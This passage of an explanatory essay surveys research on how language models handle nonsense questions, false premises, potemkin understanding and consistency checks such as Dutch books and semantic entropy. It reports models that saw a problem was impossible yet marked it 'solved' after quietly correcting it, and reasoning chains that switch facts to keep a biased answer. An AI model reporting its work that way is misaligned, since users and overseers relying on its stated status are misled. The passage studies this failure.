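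Hu and colleagues found that models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families gave clearly different probabilities to impossible events and inconceivable ones, such as baking a cake inside a sigh. People's likelihood ratings had not separated the two. Hu and colleagues also found that during training, the model OLMo began to separate inconceivable events from impossible ones before it separated impossible events from improbable ones.

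*How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) examined the layers of three early models, which are the successive stages that process the input. In the best of the three, bad grammar stood out as unusual in earlier layers than category errors like "the house eats the sandwich". Sentences that were only implausible, such as "the customer served the waitress", did not stand out in any intermediate layer. The brain recordings that Mankowitz reviewed did not separate the three kinds of sentence this cleanly.

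However, a model may assign a very low probability to a phrase such as "baking a cake inside a sigh" and still not object when a user writes it. It may instead answer a question about how long the cake should bake there, because the question is already part of the text it has to continue.

### Answering the sentence pattern

*Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe's article for MIT News, gives an example of how a model can answer a meaningless question. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" might give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical pattern but no meaning.

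In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples of facts linking two names, such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact, for instance a place's country or a work's genre, always came in its own sentence pattern. They then changed the wording and checked whether the models still gave the second name.

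| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording used in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Synonyms, same pattern | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Antonyms, same pattern | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Random words, same pattern | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, new pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern belonging to another kind of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, so the models' answers depended little on the stated relation between the two names. Using the pattern of another kind of fact cut accuracy by about half. Gibberish mostly did not produce the expected answer. Zewe writes that the models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, but this fits the results for antonyms much better than those for random words, as in the "Paris clouded" example.

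These models had learned a rule that depended partly on sentence pattern, and it passed every test that kept the pattern fixed. It is a real example of the kind of rule that grue and quus illustrate. The category error is in the question, such as "Where is Paris undefined?", which the model fails to reject, and not in the answer "France".

The evidence about commercial models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the mood of short messages. With synonyms, its accuracy was 69% on familiar patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones. But they did not know GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the pattern's original wording. Some of the difference therefore comes from comparing prompts the model had already handled well with prompts it had already handled badly. They did not test models that write out a chain of thought.

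### Nonsense in professional language

BullshitBench, a set of questions by Peter Gostev, is a more direct test. Its second version has 100 nonsensical questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to Arena, a company that ranks language models, three judge models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense.

Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share of nonsense prompts that drew clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. Newer models did not always score higher. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%, and the project's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, recorded 34 clear pushbacks out of 100 for the chat version of GPT-5.5 in May 2026. Before the autumn of 2025, models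 from every company accepted nonsense at least half of the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*.

Extra reasoning often didn't help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use a longer chain of thought to build an answer rather than to check whether the question makes sense.

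Few of the published examples are strict category errors. Aigazine's *New benchmark tests AI models with 55 nonsensical questions* describes a question from the first version about working out a vegetable garden's load-bearing capacity from its nutrient yield per square foot. A roof garden does have a load-bearing capacity, so the property suits the object, but deriving a weight limit from a measure of nutrition is a category error in the loose sense. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes a question about how much of the variation in a company's earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. The question is absurd, but a font could in principle affect how quickly customers pay. Kew's *Can your AI model smell bullsh1t?* lists some of the 13 techniques used to create the questions. A "misapplied mechanism"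 sounds close to a category error, whereas a "plausible nonexistent framework" is an invention.

Ashita Orbis argues in *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, that the benchmark rewards blunt refusal and so confuses detecting nonsense with a style of reply. The GPT-5.5 result supports this. The model clearly pushed back on 34 questions and partially on 39, where it flagged some problem but carried on, so it accepted only 27 without any challenge. Orbis also points out that a model's score correlates above 0.95 with its agreement with a top scorer. This is weaker evidence, because a top scorer pushes back on nearly every question, so agreeing with it is almost the same as scoring well. Another concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest scorer, is also one of the three judges.

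### False premises that look ordinary

A question can also make sense but rest on a false premise. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models on 350 ordinary open questions about quantum computing and 350 with a false premise, such as that Shor's algorithm solves every problem in a famous class of hard problems (it solves a few specific ones, such as factoring). GPT-5.2 Pro answered 81.4% of the ordinary questions and 64.9% of the false-premise questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 79.7% and 65.7%. Accepting the premise about Shor's algorithm is a factual mistake, not a category error, but catching a hidden category error would similarly require the model to question something the user took for granted.

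Smaller models can be much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a model that runs on users' own devices and found that it made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, such as those about the properties of things that don't exist. The rates for three comparable small models were 43 to 62 percentage points lower. The audited model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it wasn't generally cautious in a way that might have protected its users.

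Models may miss false premises partly because they detect missing information more readily than errors. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem asks for a total in dollars but states no price. When the question adds the irrelevant detail that Jones was born in Ohio, the model points out that the price is missing. When the question instead adds "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplies 14 by 3 and answers 42.

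That answer is defensible, since "given that" often introduces a supposition. The answer in another of the paper's examples is harder to defend. A question about a passage on the Normans included an invented number of charters, and the model attributed the number to the passage. This is a category error in the loose sense, because it presents a user's supposition as a documented fact, and a reader without the passage could not detect it.

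Questions written for a benchmark may also be easier than real ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum, half of them with false presuppositions. Given a random pair of one sound and one flawed question, the five models tested were more confident in their answer to the sound one 49% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 43% to 67%. The paper found a separation of 97% to 99% on SelfAware, an older benchmark, but attributes most of it to peculiarities of that benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the five models, is small and dates from 2024, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

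### Noticing a flaw and still reporting success

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption.

In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and heavy loads near one end make the other end lift off by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge measured the lifted end 2.84 mm *below* its starting position. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed. A "cannot solve" or a withheld answer counted as a rejection.

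Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Models that were better at solving valid problems were not always better at rejecting flawed ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems. Models rarely rejected valid problems, except for an open model that rejected many problems of both kinds because they were hard to calculate by hand.

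Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together missed 12 flawed problems, although all 12 replies described the flaw. In 11 of them, the model then answered a corrected version and marked the original as solved. Six of the 11 mentioned the correction in the field for reasons, and five mentioned it only in the surrounding text. An engineer who read the whole reply would have seen the flaw, but software that read only the status would have missed it.

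Older models failed in other ways. In 14 of the 30 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 made a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam problem, it took the impossible gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

When Yang and Wang replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for an explanation, three of the four models they retested rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones. AI raters judged whether each reply stated the flaw, and no human checked their judgments. These flaws are physical impossibilities rather than category errors, since a beam's end is the kind of thing that can move down. The finding is still useful for studying unnoticed errors because it shows that a model can detect a flaw and its user can still miss it.

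### Why an exam for people may not work for a model

Using a concept properly takes more than recognising that a question is sound. Teachers usually judge the rest with a short exam. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why such exams work for people and may fail for models.

A haiku is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. For this concept, *X* is the set of all relevant strings of text, such as poems and definitions. An interpretation is a function *f* from *X* to {0, 1}, where 1 means a string is valid and 0 means it is not. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ consists of *f*\* and every misunderstanding a person might have.

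A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every string in *S* must be *f*\*. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways, either thinking the pattern is 5-8-5 or accepting any three lines. A machine might instead learn to accept only 5-7-5 poems without the letter z.

| Poem | Correct rule | 5-8-5 rule | Any three lines | Machine's rule |
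|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, no z | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| 5-8-5, no z | invalid | valid | valid | invalid |
| 5-7-5, with a z | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself. A person who rejects it must have the correct rule, because people with either human misunderstanding would accept it. The machine also rejects it and so passes the exam, but it then rejects a valid haiku that contains the letter z.

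Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. A model has it if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in a keystone set but *f* ≠ *f*\*. Any string on which the two differ is a potemkin. If *F*ₗ is the set of interpretations that models might hold, an exam designed for people is valid for models when *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, although it is enough for every interpretation in *F*ₗ to also be in *F*ₕ. Nobody can list either set, so researchers have to look for potemkins by experiment.

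A model's score on a random sample of exam questions about a concept predicts its score on more questions of the same kind, but it is doubtful whether the score also predicts how well the model uses the concept in other tasks.

### How often models misapplied concepts they could define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used definitions as the keystone test of understanding, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

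Each model was then given three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly. In classification, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as including a particular word. In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
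|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers. A model that guessed between yes and no would be wrong half of the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the figure to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models classified almost three-quarters of the examples correctly. The researchers did not rescale the other two tasks, where guessing would hardly ever succeed.

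In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. This is the reverse of Ryle's example of parishioners who know their way around their parish but can't draw a map of it.

Most potemkins are not category errors in either sense. If a model calls a pair of words a slant rhyme when it is not one, that is a wrong answer. But if the model also gives a definition that rules out its answer, the two contradict each other, and the inference is incoherent. Some of these errors are easy to notice; for example, anyone who reads the verse aloud will hear that it doesn't rhyme.

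### Letting the model grade itself

Potemkins could arise in two ways. A model might have a slightly wrong concept and apply it consistently, or it might apply conflicting versions of the concept on different occasions. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to distinguish these by asking nine models to write five true and five false instances of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each instance it had written was a true one.

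The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches, so that, again, guessing scores 1. The average score was 0.22, meaning mismatches in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 0.04 and 0.03. A model with a stable but mistaken concept would also score near 0, so a low score shows only that a model is consistent.

A second automated procedure extended self-grading to a wider range of subjects:

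1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The procedure continues only if the answer is correct.
2. The model writes five more questions that rely on the same concept.
3. It answers each of them, and also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error in it.
4. In a fresh query, it grades the answers. Each time it rejects an answer meant to be correct, or accepts one meant to be wrong, the researchers count a potemkin.

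In one case Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases because a grader that understood the concept would have accepted the answer.

The average rate was 0.62 after doubling, so the grade was the opposite of what was expected 31% of the time. The paper describes this as a lower bound, because the rate doesn't count cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. The bound is less secure for the deliberately wrong answers, because a model may understand the concept but fail to introduce a real error, or introduce one so subtle that it later overlooks it.

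The two self-grading tests also rank the models so differently that they can hardly both be measuring understanding as a single quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the more coherent models, with a score of 0.09, but had the worst rate in the second procedure, 0.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the worst incoherence scores but the best rate in the second procedure, 0.36.

### Slips, hard tasks and disputed labels

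The sample of 32 concepts from three fields is small, and some results for individual models are based on very few answers. Each model wrote one instance per concept in the generation task, so its game theory score depends on at most nine answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of its game theory tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of its tasks on psychological biases.

Some tasks also required much more than understanding the concept. One type of game theory prompt asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Sometimes no number could appear twice in the table. A student who understood Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that their tasks were not too hard for people, and that the models made mistakes a person who understood the concept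 would not make. But they report no scores from people doing the same tasks.

Some of the answers counted as correct are open to dispute. For psychological biases, the models had to decide whether a Reddit poster showed, for example, "naive cynicism", and the correct label was the majority view of three psychologists. The models disagreed with that label in 31% to 41% of cases, and some of those disagreements may be reasonable.

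The most serious difficulty is telling misunderstandings from slips. An interpretation *f* assigns one fixed verdict to each string, but a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Even a poet who understands haiku will sometimes miscount syllables, and if *f* recorded her verdicts, a single miscount would make it differ from *f*\*. A potemkin rate counts slips and misunderstandings together.

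Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter exam, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Passing it made the models only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But that is a demanding standard, since a model that understood a concept and got 5% of questions wrong would answer all ten correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

The distinction matters to users because slips and misunderstandings need different remedies. If a model slips at random, asking again or taking a majority vote over several answers will remove most of the errors. A stable misunderstanding will produce the same wrong answer each time, and the repetition may make that answer look more trustworthy.

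### Models of 2026

The closest thing to a repetition with newer models is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). It uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead of existing concepts. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each rule, the model also had to write a program that carries it out, judge whether five new pairs follow it, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

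On 400 public puzzles, the five models produced the correct grid 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five added tasks for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that fails any one task fails the combined measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed each of the five tasks 76% to 88% of the time. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all five on 40% of the puzzles, but it did so on 58%.

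A closer parallel to the potemkin rate is how often a model misjudged a pair after writing a program that solved the puzzle. The error rates below come from counts that Beger and colleagues report. The last column is based on 50 puzzles they designed themselves so that no model could have seen them in training.

| Model | Public puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 18% |
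| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.5% | 21% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 16.6% | 30% |

The corresponding figure for the older models and their 32 concepts was 27.5%. The material is too different for a strict comparison, and the figures for new puzzles are based on only 50 to 295 judgements per model. Still, the gap between stating a rule and applying it remains, and it seems wider on unfamiliar material. Beger and colleagues mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, which probably worsened the results. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tasks on 38% of the public puzzles with its thinking budget and 22% without it.

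Beger and colleagues also emphasise that when a model's program was correct and its answer on another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. They see this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because a fully correct program could never agree with a wrong answer. The 21% mostly reflects programs that solved the original puzzle but failed on other cases. The figure does show that the model had usually written down a rule that would have prevented the mistake.

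Some evidence suggests that many of the failures are slips rather than stable misunderstandings. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. Beger and colleagues also retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. Setting each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and setting a single task five times did so in 20.2%. Without the task of creating a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so varying the task exposed hardly more failures than repeating it. However, choosing puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed probably excluded most of its stable misunderstandings.

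The models were worst at rejecting mistakes that people had made. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong grids that came from human attempts or were handwritten by the puzzle's designer, but at most 23% of those produced by a deliberately damaged program. A few examples never determine a rule completely, so some of the grids marked wrong may fit another reasonable rule. But human mistakes often come from a plausible misreading of the rule, and a model checking a person's reasoning will be given many more mistakes of that kind than random ones.

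## Checking a model's answers against one another

Most of the tests described so far needed an answer key. Nobody has one for events that have not happened yet, or for chess positions that no human can judge as well as the machine. People can still compare a model's answers with one another in these cases. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and it often doesn't take an expert to see the contradiction. Researchers call this comparison a consistency check, and the self-grading in the potemkin study was a simple example.

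### A guaranteed loss

Suppose a model forecasts the fortunes of a new drug. It gives a probability of 0.5 that the drug will pass its trial (*A*), 0.4 that the regulator will approve it if it passes (*B* given *A*), and 0.3 that it will both pass and win approval (*A* and *B*). None of these numbers looks odd. But if the drug has a 50% chance of passing, and then a 40% chance of approval, the probability of both has to be

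P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

A gambler can turn the discrepancy into money by offering the model three bets, each of them fair by the model's own numbers:

1. The model pays $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the drug passes and wins approval.
2. The model sells, for $40, a ticket worth $100 if the drug wins approval. If the drug fails its trial, the model refunds the $40.
3. The model sells, for $20, a ticket worth $40 if the drug passes its trial.

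| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and wins approval | +$70 | −$60 | −$20 | −$10 |
| Passes, no approval | −$30 | +$40 | −$20 | −$10 |
| Fails its trial | −$30 | $0 | +$20 | −$10 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simpler case, in which someone believes both a claim and its negation to degree 0.51. That person would pay $1.02 for two bets that together pay exactly $1.

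The sure loss proves that the model's three numbers can't all be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong. Lowering the third to 0.2, raising the second to 0.6, or raising the first to 0.75 would each make the numbers coherent. The inference is incoherent, but it need not involve a category error.

### Rules that correct answers must obey

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) introduced this approach. It uses groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong. The paper's method is still relevant, though its numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

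"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" begins with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Hardly anyone could say whether a position deserves 0.3 or 0.4, but a beginner can see that rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference when there are no pawns and no castling. On 200,000 such positions, these changes moved the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0 after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

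Failures this rare are easy to miss. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large contradictions when they used a program to evolve positions that provoked them, instead of picking positions at random.

For their second subject, forecasting, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sets of related questions and counted strong consistency violations, meaning those that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

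| What should hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a sprint record never get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*) = P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better except on the last rule, Bayes' rule. The scoring explains part of this contrast, because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the discrepancy only for that rule. A difference of 0.04 between the two products that should be equal under Bayes' rule therefore counted as a strong violation.

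Bayes' rule is the most useful of the four for finding category errors in the loose sense, because it can expose the confusion behind the misread p-value. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, 10% of people test positive for it, and 90% of those who have it test positive. A model that swaps the two conditional probabilities will give 90% as the share of people testing positive who have the disease. Multiplying each conditional probability by its base rate should give the same figure for the share of people who have the disease and test positive. Instead, the first gives 0.9 × 1% = 0.9% and the second gives 0.9 × 10% = 9%, which is impossible anyway if only 1% of people have the disease. The check reveals the error without requiring anyone to know the right answer, which is 9% of those who test positive.

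Fixing one contradiction doesn't necessarily fix others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions on 1,560 real suspects and on altered copies of their records. In 78 cases, the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect's record was worse. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks an extra crime should improve a suspect's chances.

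### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

A forecaster can be free of contradictions and still be badly informed. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested how closely consistency correlates with accuracy. They used ten consistency rules, including the one that the drug forecast breaks. To put all violations on one scale, they calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a market where each purchase moves the price. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing. The drug forecast scores about 0.013, so it fails.

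OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, broke the rule about opposites 58% of the time and the rule from the drug example 41% of the time on questions from prediction markets. On questions generated from news articles, it broke them 52% and 66% of the time, respectively.

Paleka and colleagues then used questions about events that had already happened but were too recent to be in the models' training data, so they could compare consistency with accuracy without waiting for outcomes. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Across the forecasters, violations of the drug-example rule correlated with inaccuracy at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, breaking that rule did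 not indicate inaccuracy.

The high correlations don't mean that consistency makes forecasts accurate, because better models tend to be better at both and the comparison included few forecasters. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit, the forecasts fit the chosen rule more closely but did not reliably become more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. That forecaster would fail on the drug example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and this may help explain why that rule was more informative.

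### The same question turned round

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) applied an even simpler check to factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "is *X* larger than *Y*?" and "is *Y* larger than *X*?", in which one answer had to be yes and the other no. Fifteen leading models and one with only basic training answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

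One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that they are on different continents, so neither is meaningfully south of the other, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

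"South of" can relate places on different continents, and the first argument depends on this. The second argument implies that using the phrase this way is a category error. The two replies are therefore inconsistent, and the second is wrong about what counts as a category error.

Someone who reads only the first reply will find no error, because its premises are true, its reasoning is valid and its conclusion is correct. A reader of the second might object, but this example is unusually easy. In other pairs the model gave a film one release date in the first reply and a different date in the second, which let it give the same answer both times. Each argument is valid if its date is right. A careful reader could look up the date and find one false fact, but would have to compare the two replies to learn that the model leans towards "no" whichever way the question is put. Among the pairs that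 Arcuschin and colleagues flagged, models changed only the facts in about half (52% in the median model) and switched arguments in 45%, with or without changing facts.

The researchers flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a broader tendency to answer yes or no on similar questions. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with the longest thinking budget, because it reasoned at greater length and invented grounds for a yes or a no on some questions that it had declined to answer with the short budget for lack of information.

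The lowest rates may mean little. An earlier version of the study, with more ambiguous questions, found rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the final set is still ambiguous. The rates for the weaker models are too high for ambiguity to explain, and a repeat with a hundred answers per question, for the eight models with the lowest rates, confirmed about three-quarters of the flagged pairs. (Whether a written argument reflects how a model reached its answer is a separate question, which these comparisons can only partly address.)

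### Asking the same question ten times

Reversing a question takes some thought about what the question means. Repeating it takes none, and a model that samples its words at random may answer differently each time. The difficulty is to tell a different answer from a different wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve it as follows:

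1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Sort the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability of each meaning. The simplest estimate is the share of the ten answers in that group.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each meaning and the sum runs over all the groups.

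The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.3, if they all mean different things. One question in the study is about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a similar one, G12D. If seven of ten answers were G12C and three were G12D, the entropy would be −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61, a sign that the user should not rely on any single answer.

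Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the lower semantic entropy 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For entropy calculated from the exact wording, the figure was 69%. The method also raises false alarms. For one question, it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and treated the model as uncertain, although both were acceptable.

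Semantic entropy can catch a category error that a model makes only some of the time. If a model reported a mean region in three runs out of ten and a table of counts in the other seven, the answers would fall into two groups. But Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they expressly exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently.

### Scattered errors and steady ones

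Statisticians have an old way of separating these two kinds of error. If a model answers the same question many times, its average squared error is

error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the distance from the average answer to the correct one, and the variance measures how far the answers scatter around their own average.

Suppose a field measures 8 metres by 12, so its perimeter is 40 metres and its area is 96 square metres. One model, asked for the perimeter five times, answers 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50. The average is correct, so the bias is 0, but the variance is 50. Another model makes the category error of calculating the area instead, and answers 96 every time. Its variance is 0, but its bias is 56 and its squared error is 3,136.

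In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured what share of various models' errors came from variance. They call this share "error-incoherence", which differs from the incoherence in the drug forecast. A model that gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on every attempt would have no variance but would still lose $10 to the gambler. An early critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, criticises the paper and its publicity for switching between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence".

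Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, general knowledge and repairs to real software. They usually took at least 30 samples per question and adapted the formula to multiple-choice answers. On all of these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had a less regular effect. Among the Qwen3 models, variance's share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

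*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that Hägele and colleagues' main experiment, which sorts questions by average reasoning length, doesn't settle their conclusion. Harder questions get longer reasoning, so difficulty might make the answers vary. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting selects for difficulty, and a second comparison partly answers the objection. They split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half again had the larger share of variance, at nearly the same accuracy.

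They also averaged the probabilities from several samples of o4-mini. With groups of *E* samples, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, as theory predicts, and the bias did not change. In the field example, averaging ten answers would cut the first model's variance from 50 to 5, but the second model would still answer 96.

If more of the error in long chains of reasoning is scatter, then repeating a question should expose more of it. But repetition shows only the scatter, and Hägele and colleagues needed questions with known answers to measure the bias. Bias could also be a small share of the errors in a long task and still cause many of them. And some actions can't be undone and repeated, such as a payment an agent has already sent.

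### Signs of an early commitment

A steady error might leave a trace within a single answer. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the probabilities that models assign to each token as they write. They distinguish committed failures, in which the model settles early on a wrong line of reasoning and follows it to the end, from persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles and signs of uncertainty build up throughout the text.

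They calculated several measures of uncertainty for the first 128 tokens of an answer, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. For each length, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. They classed a combination of model and test as committed if some early portion predicted failure better than the full text, and as persistent if the full text was best. There were 14 committed combinations and 9 persistent ones.

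The evidence that these are two distinct processes is thin. Thoria and colleagues report that the early portion beat the full text in all 14 committed cases, but they had defined a committed case as one where it did. They also chose the best of several early portions, which makes a positive result more likely by chance. The average advantage was 0.013 on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1. Only a few combinations individually showed an advantage clear enough to rule out chance.

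A signal from within one answer might help where agreement between answers cannot. Thoria and colleagues tested this with three models on graduate-level science questions, sampling 15 answers to each. Agreement between answers predicted errors much better than uncertainty within one answer (about 0.78 against 0.42). Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, a gain within the range of chance for each model. The committed model gained the least, although the theory suggests it should gain the most.

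### Ten identical answers

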